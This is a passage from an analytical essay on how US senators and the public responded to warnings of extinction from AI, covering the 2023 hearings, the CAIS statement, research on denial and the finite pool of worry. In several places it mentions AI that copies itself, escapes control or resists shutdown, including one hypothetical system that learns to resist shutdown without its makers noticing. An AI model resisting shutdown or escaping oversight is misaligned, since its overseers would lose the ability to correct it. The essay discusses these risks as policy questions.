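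Ten weeks later, Blumenthal chaired another hearing, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the witnesses. His opening statement (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*) almost reversed his remark to Altman. He spoke of AI that copies itself and resists being turned off, and of "potentially even human extinction", which he said many experts had raised. He still worried about employment, and said the dangers were "not just extinction, but the loss of jobs". Between the hearings, several hundred researchers and executives, including Altman, had signed a public statement about extinction, and Blumenthal had read the new witnesses' testimony. He may have had other reasons for mentioning jobs in May, but he didn't hold a settled belief that warnings of extinction were really about work.

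### Answering an easier question

People who face a hard question sometimes answer an easier one without noticing. Kahneman and Frederick (2012), in *Representativeness Revisited*, a chapter first published in 2002, called this attribute substitution. When the attribute in question (the target attribute) is hard to judge, people report a related one that comes to mind at once (the heuristic attribute). Someone estimating what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may instead report how easily he can think of couples who broke up quickly.

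There is good experimental evidence that this happens. In the text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2018) describes a study that used a sketch of Tom W., a fictional graduate student who was orderly, rather dull and not very sociable. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The experimenters had warned the second group that the sketch was unreliable, so they should have relied mostly on how many students each field has. Instead, their average rankings matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly (correlation 0.97). Field size can't explain the match, because the experimenters had written the sketch to resemble students in the smaller fields.

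A second study seems closer to what happened in the Senate. Researchers asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, presumably because the students still had their love lives in mind. Blumenthal had talked about displaced workers in his opening remarks and brought them up again just before he quoted Altman. Job loss is also much easier to picture than the end of humanity.

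But the theory doesn't fit perfectly. According to Kahneman, people don't notice when they substitute one question for another, and they change or drop their answer once they notice. Blumenthal openly guessed at what somebody else "may" have meant. When Marcus questioned this reading a few minutes later, Blumenthal neither withdrew it nor defended it. His reading could as easily have been a careless guess as a mental shortcut, and we can't tell which from one exchange.

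An experiment could test for substitution. Researchers might copy the Tom W. design and have one group rank AI systems by the threat they pose to jobs while another ranks them by the threat they pose to human survival. The list would need to include systems that experts would rank very differently on the two threats, such as a customer-service chatbot and a model that can design viruses. If the two groups' rankings still nearly matched, that would be strong evidence of substitution. Answers to Pew's 2025 open question suggest that the rankings might differ, because loss of control came up more often than jobs.

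### Two centuries of worry about machines and work

Jobs come to mind easily partly because people have long argued about machines and work. The American Historical Association (2017) traces the argument back to the Luddites, who smashed power looms in the early 19th century. Economists were divided at the time. David Ricardo, the most influential of them, first thought that machinery would benefit everyone after some temporary unemployment. He changed his mind in the third edition of his *Principles* and concluded that replacing workers with machines could harm them (World Economic Forum, *Death to machines?*, 2014).

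Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, put the replacement of workers first among three recurring fears about technology. They note that during the Great Depression, John Maynard Keynes wrote about technology and unemployment, while Alvin Hansen feared instead that innovation had run out. The technology think tank ITIF (2018) presented several alarms about machines and jobs as though they were current, then revealed that they came from 1927, 1962, 1964 and 1983.

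The American automation scare of the early 1960s produced much of the language that Blumenthal used. In 1963 *Life* magazine photographed a new machine tool surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*. President Kennedy had already asked Congress to retrain several hundred thousand workers whose skills were out of date, in the speech now famous for proposing a Moon landing (Conversable Economist, 2014). President Johnson set up a national commission on automation in August 1964, even though unemployment had fallen back to about 5%. A senator worried about automation in 2023 could therefore draw on a diagnosis and a remedy that were about sixty years old.

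Some of the warnings from that time were about more than work. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wrote to Johnson that computers joined to self-regulating machines would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. It also claimed, in a passage quoted by New Statesman (2013), that this system was already reorganizing society "to meet its own needs". The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) reports that Francis Sayre, the dean of Washington's cathedral, worried more about automation than about nuclear war. He was thinking of machines that would run society, and of who would tell them what kind of society people wanted. That is fairly close to the modern worry about the goals of AI systems. But both warnings are remembered as part of a scare about automation, a word that most people connect with jobs, so Blumenthal may not have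 been the first to hear a fear about control as a fear about employment.

This history also bears on why people at the White House laughed. Lewis thought the long record of failed prophecies was a good reason to doubt warnings about AI. Predictions of mass unemployment have a record at least as long, and Mokyr and colleagues write that living standards rose and the predicted calamities largely failed to happen. Yet nobody in the hearing room found Blumenthal's nightmare about job loss funny, so a record of failure can't be enough to make a warning seem ridiculous. It probably matters more that everyone knows of somebody who lost a job to a machine, even if the economy as a whole recovered.

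### What senators and witnesses had to gain

Legislators might also prefer to talk about jobs because they know what to do about them. Congress has labour committees, programmes it can expand, and unions and employers that lobby it. It had nothing comparable for loss of control of AI. When Dick Durbin of Illinois asked which existing agency could respond to the dangers the witnesses described, Marcus said that several could help in part but that the country probably needed a new cabinet-level organization.

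This explains the hearing as a whole better than it explains Blumenthal's remark. The subcommittee did not deal with labour, and most of its members asked about matters they had already worked on. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked how Nashville's songwriters would get paid. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, who chaired the committee responsible for elections, had got ChatGPT to write a tweet that sent voters to a made-up address. Only Blumenthal and Hawley talked about job losses in any detail. Senators most often compared AI to social media, which they felt Congress had failed to regulate in time. Altman objected to that comparison, saying it was tempting "to use the frame of social media" but that AI was different. He made no such objection when Blumenthal talked about jobs.

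Altman had reasons to talk about jobs rather than explain the sentence from 2015. He could describe his product as a tool under people's control and promise that work would improve. Explaining the sentence would have meant telling the Senate that the technology his company was building might kill everyone. The Japan Times contrasted Blumenthal's concrete nightmare with Altman's vaguer one, and wrote that the senators seemed to go along with Altman's view that jobs would get better.

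Altman did address the larger danger elsewhere in the hearing, however. He told Kennedy that the government should license the most capable AI systems and test whether a model could copy itself and escape. A sceptic could reply that licensing would suit a company already in the lead, and Marcus warned that heavy rules might keep out small competitors. When Altman answered Blumenthal about jobs, he may have wanted to avoid sounding like the man whose prediction had made the briefing room laugh in March. Or he may have answered only the last part of a two-part question, as people often do. Still, he had less excuse than Blumenthal because he knew what the sentence meant.

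Altman's optimism about employment later changed somewhat. *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s* (Jackson, 2025) reported his prediction that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear.

### How worried workers are

Blumenthal misread Altman, but he was right that people worry about their jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September that 27% of American workers worried technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026) called this a new high. The survey question is about technology in general, but AI is the obvious reason for such a quick rise.

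Many more people worry about other people's jobs. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The gap between 71% and 27% resembles the one YouGov found. The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026) reports that a majority feared job losses from AI in a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll. The two Reuters/Ipsos results don't establish that concern fell, because the polls may have asked different questions.

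TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, from August 2026, reports that job replacement was still Americans' main fear about AI, which doesn't match Pew's result from the year before. Opinion may have changed, or people may answer differently when they choose from a list than when they use their own words.

Whether AI is reducing employment is harder to establish. In 2025, economists at Stanford used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The same year, the Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole American labour market and found no discernible disruption since the release of ChatGPT. These findings could both be right, because young people in a few occupations make up a small part of the workforce, and firms that need fewer people often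 stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. AI has improved a great deal since then, so neither study is a good guide to its effect on employment by late 2026.

### The case for putting jobs first

A legislator could understand the warning about extinction and still reasonably think that Congress should deal with jobs first. Job losses are more certain than extinction, and they may come sooner. The expert witnesses gave senators some reason to think so. Marcus said in May 2023 that artificial general intelligence was not that close, and Altman said he wasn't sure how far away more dangerous systems were.

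Senators may also do more good by working on job loss, because Congress knows how to help people who lose their jobs, while nobody at the hearing could say with confidence how to keep control of a system more capable than its makers. Senators also represent voters, and workers who fear for their income deserve their attention whether or not a larger danger exists.

In one version of the warning, losing bargaining power at work is an early step towards losing control. A policy that keeps people in work would then also protect their ability to object later. Campaigners make a more tactical argument, that worry about jobs will bring people into a coalition that later supports stricter controls.

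I think these arguments justify giving jobs a good deal of attention, but some are weaker than they look. The argument from timing depends on forecasts that experts have often revised. A remedy such as an international agreement might also take so long to negotiate that work has to start well before the danger is near. And none of these arguments excuses misreading a warning. Blumenthal could have said that he knew Altman meant extinction but was himself more worried about jobs. Altman could then have disagreed, and the audience would have learned that the head of OpenAI had once thought his technology might kill everyone.

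### What each remedy would do

The two frames lead to different laws. Suppose a company trains a system that can do most office work and has also learned to resist shutdown, without its makers noticing. Thousands of clerks lose their jobs. Retraining moves some of them into other work, income support pays their rent in the meantime, and a tax on the company pays for both. These measures succeed as employment policy, but they don't address the system's resistance to shutdown.

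| Remedy | Effect for displaced workers | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Helps those who can find other work | None, and it may speed up the use of AI |
| Income support | Replaces some lost pay | None directly |
| Taxes on automation | Pay for support and may slow job losses | Small, unless high enough to discourage development |
| Safety testing | Little | Can reveal dangerous abilities if the tests are good enough |
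| Limits on development | Delay job losses | Prevent or delay the most dangerous systems where the limits apply |
| International agreement | Delays job losses in more countries | Makes it harder to evade limits by moving abroad |

Stopping companies from building more capable AI systems would also delay the job losses those systems would cause, but most employment policies, such as generous support for the unemployed, wouldn't prevent a country from losing control of AI. Some might even slightly increase that risk. Montgomery wanted to prepare workers for "partnering with AI technologies", which is sensible advice for a worker but would also bring more AI into use. Taxes are the main exception, since a heavy enough tax on computing power would work much like a limit on development.

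The remedies in the lower half of the table have gaps too. At the hearing, Altman and Marcus talked mainly about checks before a model's public release. A system that could copy itself might do so before any such check, during training or while the company was using it internally. Altman suggested basing the licence threshold on computing power or, preferably, on what a model can do. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent for international oversight, and argued that America's influence over the supply of advanced chips would help the country set standards. But he opposed a six-month pause in training, and Blumenthal agreed that the rest of the world would not wait.

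Within the hearing, the witnesses' answers varied with how senators framed the risk. When Blumenthal asked about jobs, Montgomery offered training courses. When Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that someone might use AI to kill everyone, Altman proposed a licensing agency, tests for dangerous abilities and independent audits. The comparison is imperfect because Kennedy had asked the witnesses for any reforms they liked. Their existing views mattered at least as much as the question, since Montgomery answered Kennedy by proposing transparency and rules for high-risk uses, much as she had in her opening statement.

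Blumenthal's own proposals are better evidence, and they suggest that a jobs frame doesn't limit a legislator to jobs policy. In July 2023 he still called unemployment potentially one of the worst nightmares, but the measures he listed were licensing, outside testing, limits on uses in elections and nuclear warfare, transparency, and research into countermeasures against AI that escapes control. None of them would retrain or pay displaced workers. His misreading in May deprived the public of an explanation from Altman, but it doesn't seem to have narrowed what he wanted Congress to do.

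### What happened at later hearings

The July hearing had already broken the pattern, and a Senate hearing in May 2025 departed from it in another way. Altman testified again, alongside executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the computing company CoreWeave, at a hearing on American competitiveness. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi reports that nobody mentioned existential risk, catastrophic risks hardly came up, and the only worry anyone acknowledged was the effect on jobs. He thinks AI could well kill everyone and wrote most of the dialogue as satirical paraphrase, so his account is better evidence of what the hearing left out than of its tone.

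He also thought Altman played down even unemployment. In 2023 Altman had asked for an agency that could take away a company's licence. Two years later, he said it would be "disastrous" to make developers have their systems vetted before release. Most senators now wanted to know how America could beat China. No witness at this hearing warned about extinction, so there was no such warning to turn into one about jobs. The closest thing to one was a joke by Tim Sheehy of Montana, who said the testimony helped him sleep at night when he worried about "Terminator and Skynet". He then asked each witness to say, in five words or less, what the government should do to win the AI race.

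## The 2023 statement on extinction risk and the people who rejected it

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement signed by AI researchers, executives and others. Altman signed it, two weeks after the hearing at which he left his earlier sentence about extinction unexplained. The signatories wanted the world to make preventing human extinction from AI a priority, together with other dangers to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. It would be hard to mistake this for a warning about jobs, but many people still rejected it. Some of them told researchers why, so there is more evidence here than laughter or a senator's guess.

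### A sentence that rivals could sign

Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed the statement. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and led AI research at Meta, had not signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said that Meta's other leaders had not signed either. The signatories listed on the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* also include people from outside AI, among them a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the Harvard constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe.

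Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept the text short on purpose. He told Roose that a long list of proposed measures "dilutes the message". Chan and O'Brien, of the Associated Press, reported that he wanted to include scientists who disagreed about which risks were most likely and what to do about them. The pause letter had called for a specific measure two months earlier, and few people at the leading laboratories had signed it. Altman opposed a pause but signed the statement, which didn't mention one.

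Hendrycks also wanted people in the industry who had worried only in private to speak openly, and he described the statement as a "coming-out" for them. He said that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers", which is an example of pluralistic ignorance, as in the smoke experiment. In its introduction to the statement, the center said it hoped to create "common knowledge", so that worried experts would know about one another and know that the others knew too.

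Because the statement is only one sentence long, it doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction, how likely that is or what anyone should do. Readers who didn't trust the signatories had no argument to examine, only an expression of worry.

### Why some Americans disagreed

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* cites an earlier survey by the organization in which 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement and 26% disagreed. For a follow-up in 2023, the researchers recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to explain their answers briefly in their own words. They then grouped the comments from the 342 people who disagreed according to the reasons people stated, not reasons the comments might imply. One comment could count under several reasons.

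The most common reason, given in 36% of these comments, was that other problems mattered more. Many people objected to the statement's comparison of AI with other risks ("It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote), and others named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Some of the disagreement was therefore about ranking AI alongside other risks rather than about extinction, and some of these people may well have supported action on AI. Younger respondents gave this reason more often than older ones (43% against 28%), but the researchers found this difference in an exploratory analysis and want a larger study to confirm it.

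Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, though some worried about other harms, such as governments using it against their own people. A further 22% said AI was not a threat yet. One person had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Many seemed to think they didn't need to worry because AI was weak in 2023, without considering how fast it might improve or how long preparations would take.

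Only 2.9% dismissed the warning as science fiction, about ten people out of 1,101, which is surprising after the laughter at the White House. Ridicule may be rarer than campaigners believe, or people may mock less when a researcher is paying them to explain their views. The researchers did not weight the sample to match the population, so these percentages are rough.

They also warn that the reasons may be rationalizations. People can dislike the statement first and find a reason afterwards without noticing. Or people may have several reasons, so a good reply to the one they wrote down would not change their opinion. Campaigners who speak of denial make a stronger claim, that people reject the warning because it is unwelcome.

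### Three things people can deny

In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) distinguished three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people say that something didn't happen or isn't true. In interpretive denial, they accept the fact but deny its meaning, often by renaming it, as when officials call a forced expulsion a "transfer of populations". In implicatory denial, they accept both the fact and its meaning but deny what follows for them, like a witness who sees a mugging clearly but thinks it has nothing to do with him.

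Cohen met all of these in the 1990s, after he helped document the torture of Palestinian detainees in Israel. People replied that it didn't happen, that it wasn't really torture, and that it was justified anyway. They also called the human rights organization he worked with biased or gullible. Such attacks on the messenger are common in the debate about AI too.

Cohen cautioned that some denials are true and made in good faith. He also described a "denial paradox". To say that a woman is in denial when she says "I didn't know", one has to assume that she did know. The accuser therefore needs evidence about both the world and what she knew.

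Kari Marie Norgaard, an American sociologist, used Cohen's categories to study a Norwegian community of about 14,000 people that she called Bygdaby. She arrived in 2000, at the start of Norway's second-warmest winter in 130 years. The snow came two months late. The ski resort opened on December 26 with a single run of artificial snow, and a woman drowned when she fell through thin ice on the lake.

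In *We Don't Really Want to Know* (2006), Norgaard reported that people in Bygdaby knew about climate change and brought it up when they chatted about the weather, but that it never appeared in the local newspaper or at the political, volunteer and environmental meetings she attended. A teacher told her, "We live in one way and we think in another." Norgaard interviewed 46 people and met nobody who dismissed the problem as insignificant.

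She concluded that the community organized its denial through everyday manners. People expected one another to stay optimistic and in control, and to focus on local matters. They also had stock stories that made Norway's part in the problem look small, such as that it was a little country, that America was worse, or that Norwegian gas was cleaner than coal. These manners and stories were convenient in a country that had grown rich on oil. Unlike the people in the smoke experiment, who misread one another's calm, the people of Bygdaby knew that their neighbours had noticed the missing snow and still avoided the subject.

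In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, Norgaard traces the idea to the psychiatrist Robert Lifton, who thought everybody in the nuclear age lives a double life, knowing that a war could kill them and everyone they love at any moment but carrying on with their routines. In *Implicatory denial*, Norgaard (2017) argues that more information alone won't change this, and that people need to be able to talk about the danger without breaking a social rule.

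Her evidence for the silence is good, but she admits she can't prove that denial caused the inaction. One mother in Bygdaby said that many people think, "I can't do anything about it anyway." That is nearly true for a town of 14,000, so people there may keep quiet because they see no use in talking about the problem, rather than because they are in denial.

### Sorting the survey's reasons

Each of the reasons that Rethink Priorities collected could be a form of denial, and each could also be ordinary disagreement.

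| Reason for rejecting the statement | Share of those who disagreed | What the person might be denying | The same reason as ordinary disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | What the risk demands | A comparison of several dangers |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | The fact | A forecast that differs from the signatories' |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | The fact, or what it demands now | A judgement about timing |
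| People will control AI | 8.8% | The fact | Trust in engineers or regulators, or a mistake about how AI works |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | What the risk demands | A view that the gains justify some risk |
| AI isn't capable of harm | 5.0% | The fact | A judgement about AI in 2023, or a mistake |
| The warning is science fiction | 2.9% | The meaning of the warning | A guess about where the worry comes from |

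The factual mistakes are the easiest to deal with. Several people wrote that AI does only what its programmers tell it to do, which is wrong about systems that developers train rather than write line by line. People can be wrong about this without being in denial. One respondent admitted to not fully understanding AI and asked why nobody could just shut the computer off. That is a fair question, and someone avoiding the answer would probably not have asked it.

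Putting other problems first looks most like what Norgaard saw, because people can do it while accepting that AI is dangerous. But the people of Bygdaby carried on as normal, whereas many of these respondents wanted governments to work on climate change or nuclear war instead. They had weighed one danger against another, as the signatories had invited them to do in their statement.

People who accepted the warning are better candidates for implicatory denial, such as the voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely but gave other issues priority. The company heads who signed the statement are also candidates, since Roose noted that many in the industry were racing to build the technology they warned about. Some of them argue that less careful rivals would build it anyway, which resembles the Norwegian argument about gas and coal. The argument may be sound, as the one about gas may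 have been, but people who make it have a lot of money at stake and ought to check it with particular care.

In motivated reasoning, people reach the conclusion they want by examining unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence. An experiment can detect this by changing the motive while keeping the evidence the same. In 2014, two psychologists at Duke University did this with climate change and found that Republicans were less willing to accept the science when the proposed remedy was government regulation. Researchers could tell half of a sample that reducing the risk from AI would mean giving up the chatbots they use, tell the other half that it would require no sacrifice, and ask both how likely extinction is. A difference between the two groups' answers would be much better evidence of denial than any number of comments.

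### Bengio's account of looking away

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, Bengio recalled reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI. He understood the argument, but it didn't change how he felt about his work, and he carried on, "somehow looking the other way". He thinks people do this because they want to see themselves as good.

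This sounds like Bygdaby, but he also had reasons. He thought AI as capable as people was decades or even centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he couldn't feel threatened by them, and he doubted that anyone could design safeguards for machines nobody had yet imagined. If he had been right about all of this, carrying on would have been sensible.

Bengio changed his mind because of new evidence. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. By the following summer he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. His wish to think well of his work may have slowed him down, but it didn't stop him from following the evidence. His memory also deserves some caution, because people who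 have changed their minds often judge their former selves harshly, and "I was looking away" can be a rationalization as easily as "it was too early to worry". He asks people on both sides, including himself, to look for the feelings behind their certainty.

### What sceptical researchers argued

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect the objections of researchers who were not persuaded. They separate denialism, which dismisses the danger altogether, from scepticism, which accepts some danger but doubts its extent. They then classify all the objections by the type of "mistaken thinking" involved and promise to reveal the critics' motives. This approach assumes that the sceptics are wrong, and the objections deserve a fairer hearing.

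Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at large companies, thought the distant future was too uncertain to plan for and preferred to work on clearer problems. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in 2015 that designing safeguards for human-level AI was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks believed that people mistook real progress in one part of AI for progress towards a machine with feelings and a will of its own. Rohin Shah expected AI to fail in small ways before it failed catastrophically, and he expected people to learn from the small failures. He put the chance of things going well by default at about 90%.

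Bengio replied to most of these points in July 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He answered the argument that the danger is distant by noting that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, while nobody can rule out rapid progress. He thought consciousness was irrelevant because what matters is a system's abilities and goals. In response to the argument that we can learn as we go, he compared AI developers' instructions to laws, in which companies keep finding loopholes that legislators then patch. He doubted that people would get many attempts against something cleverer than the best lawyers. He wanted very strong evidence of safety before anyone stopped worrying. A sceptic might fairly reply that this puts the whole burden of proof on one side, and could make the same complaint about Price's low bar.

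Some of these objections are weaker now than when they were made. Littman's comparison was reasonable in 2015, but engineers now have powerful systems to study, and Ng's distant future looks much closer. Shah's argument is still unresolved, and depends on whether dangerous systems fail visibly while they are still weak enough to correct, and whether companies act on what they see. People can investigate both questions, and a theory about Shah's state of mind wouldn't help them. Some people listed as sceptics are also more worried than that label suggests. Shah works on AI safety, and his estimate leaves up to a 10% chance of things going badly, a million times the limit that Price proposed.

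### Are the warnings marketing?

People who reject the warnings also question the motives of those who give them. Many say AI companies warn of extinction to advertise. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which appeals to investors and recruits. The company can then ask for licences that small competitors would struggle to obtain. Some critics add that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Critics can point to Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies", which Capital Brief recalls in *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*.

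Commercial interest alone does not explain these warnings, because many companies that profit from AI have not issued them and some people with nothing to sell have. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large AI models, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Of those who signed, Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton had left Google to speak more freely the same month the statement came out.

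The theory fits Altman individually better. At his first Senate appearance he asked for licences, but by his second he opposed vetting before release. He may have warned of the risk while doing so helped him raise money and stopped once rules threatened his profits, or he may have become less worried. His public statements fit either explanation.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people described to her the internal debates about whether to keep future models inside the companies or to stop training more powerful ones.

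These employees mostly have a financial interest in releasing models, because AI companies earn money by selling access to them and many staff own shares. A suspicious reader could still dismiss "too powerful to release" as an old boast, since critics accused OpenAI of hype when it held back a language model called GPT-2 in 2019. A company might also profit from using a secret model for its own research. But it is hard to see what it would gain from employees who want training to stop. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many staff agree with them. The report is good evidence that these employees are sincerely worried, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are.

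Sincerity matters less than both sides tend to assume. If a man who sells fire extinguishers tells you that your kitchen is on fire, his job is a reason to check the kitchen before paying him, but not to ignore the warning. Likewise, the widespread distrust of company leaders makes sense as a reason to ask for independent tests.

### Are the worried a cult?

The other explanation is that people who fear AI belong to something like a cult, or have absorbed an ideology. The crude version of this is an insult, but there is also a serious one. Many of the people who first worried about AI knew one another, read the same few writers, lived in the same few cities and depended on the same few donors. Critics who work on AI's present harms have described the movement as homogeneous, well organized, and good at recruiting students and placing its members in influential jobs. Its central story, in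 which a greater intelligence arrives soon and brings either paradise or the end of humanity, obviously resembles a religious one. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and trace the ideas behind the pursuit of human-level AI to eugenics.

A group like this can easily fool itself. Members gain friends, status and sometimes a salary by agreeing, and they may assume that outsiders who doubt them haven't read enough. This is also motivated reasoning, but in the opposite direction from the kind campaigners complain about.

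The 2023 statement is a partial answer to the charge that people worried about AI risk are a cult. Its signatories include professors from Chinese universities, climate scientists and specialists in nuclear weapons, few of whom belonged to the original circle. Hinton and Bengio became worried late in long careers, and lost some of their pride in their work as a result. The idea is also older than the movement. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Members of the supposed cult also disagree widely with one another, as Shah's 90% figure shows.

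It is only a partial answer because the 350 signatories did not all judge the risk independently. According to Roose, the center first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and employees at the AI laboratories then added their names. Some of them must have signed partly because Hinton had. The list shows that worry had spread well beyond one subculture by May 2023, but the case for the worry has to rest on the arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on how many people accept them.

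### When disagreement counts as proof

The philosopher Karl Popper complained that psychoanalysts could explain anything a patient did. If a patient accepted the analyst's interpretation, the analyst took that as confirmation, and if the patient rejected it, the analyst called that resistance and took it as confirmation too. Campaigners who treat every objection to their warning as denial have the same problem. They take agreement as a sign that people understand the danger and disagreement as a sign that people can't face it, so nothing anyone says can count against the claim.

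An expert's acceptance and rejection of a warning can't both count in its favour: if one would raise your confidence in the warning, the other has to lower it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a warning is correct. You expect 30% of experts to reject it if it is correct, out of denial or for other reasons, and 60% to reject it if it is wrong. If an expert chosen at random rejects the warning, the chance that it is correct falls to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.30), or about 33%. If she accepts it, the chance rises to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.20), or about 64%. The possibility of denial makes her rejection less informative, but the rejection still counts against the warning.

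Cohen could speak of denial with some confidence because there was independent evidence of torture, and Norgaard could because thermometers had recorded the warm winter. Extinction from AI is a forecast that nobody can yet compare with what happened. Denial is still the right word when someone reads the list of signatories and insists that no serious scientist is worried, because anyone can check that claim. But a reader who thinks the signatories are mistaken is disagreeing with them, as LeCun did in repeated public debates with Bengio.

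## The Zurich experiments on extinction warnings and present harms

Some critics of the 2023 statement were less concerned with whether it was true than with its effects. They made the distraction claim, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. In 2024, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested at least part of this claim in experiments with 10,800 people.

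### What the critics argued

The best-known version of the claim is a June 2023 Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The journal had two main objections. The first was that doomsday talk encouraged countries to compete to build an all-powerful machine, which brought tech companies investment and weakened the case for regulating them. The second was that it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and left out other communities. The editorial ended by asking for serious discussion of "actual risks", in a passage Price and Connelly (2023) quote in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*.

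BMJ's essay *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (spring 2024) made a more psychological argument, warning that misinformation and loss of privacy look trivial next to annihilation. It asked, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that the unknowns in long-range forecasts grow so fast that planning around them is impractical.

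These arguments are stronger together. People and institutions have limited attention, and anyone who takes extinction seriously will tend to put it first because it is worse than any other harm. A woman who can't get a loan because of a biased program will then have to wait for help. Companies gain from the delay because a rule about lending software would affect what they sell this year, while rules for a machine that doesn't exist yet cost them nothing.

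The word "distraction" also implies that extinction deserves less attention, and by writing of "actual risks", Nature assumes that extinction isn't one. Price developed his argument for a low bar partly in reply to this editorial. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could agree that attention has moved away from present harms but think that it should have. An experiment can't settle that disagreement, though it can show whether concern about present harms falls when people read about extinction.

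### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that concern about one danger reduces concern about another. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who wrote about it in 1991. Weber (2006) applied the idea to climate change and warned that frightening people about the climate might make them worry less about other things.

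Her main evidence was an experiment in which Argentine farmers planned the same season's crops under two scenarios, the second of which added a forecast of unfavourable weather. In each scenario, they rated their worry about politics, climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. With the forecast, their worry about climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing about Argentine politics had changed. A finite pool of worry may explain the fall. The farmers may also have used the scale to compare the four worries with one another, in which case a lower rating for politics needn't mean they felt calmer about it.

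The Covid-19 pandemic was a much bigger test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Their answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about the respondent's own family, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. But the share of British tweets that mentioned climate fell by more than half over roughly the same period. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that sharing of climate stories on American Facebook dropped by 80% as the virus spread.

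Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As the pandemic took hold, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Sisco and colleagues, including Weber herself, concluded that attention may be finite but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

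Worries can even rise together. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly concerned about extreme weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected relatively little. Concern didn't rise steadily with the war's effect, however, as the group in between was the least concerned, at 40%. The results may also just reflect anxious people giving high answers to every question about danger.

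Based on this research, one would have guessed that extinction warnings wouldn't much reduce people's worry about bias or jobs, but might make them talk about these problems less.

### The three experiments

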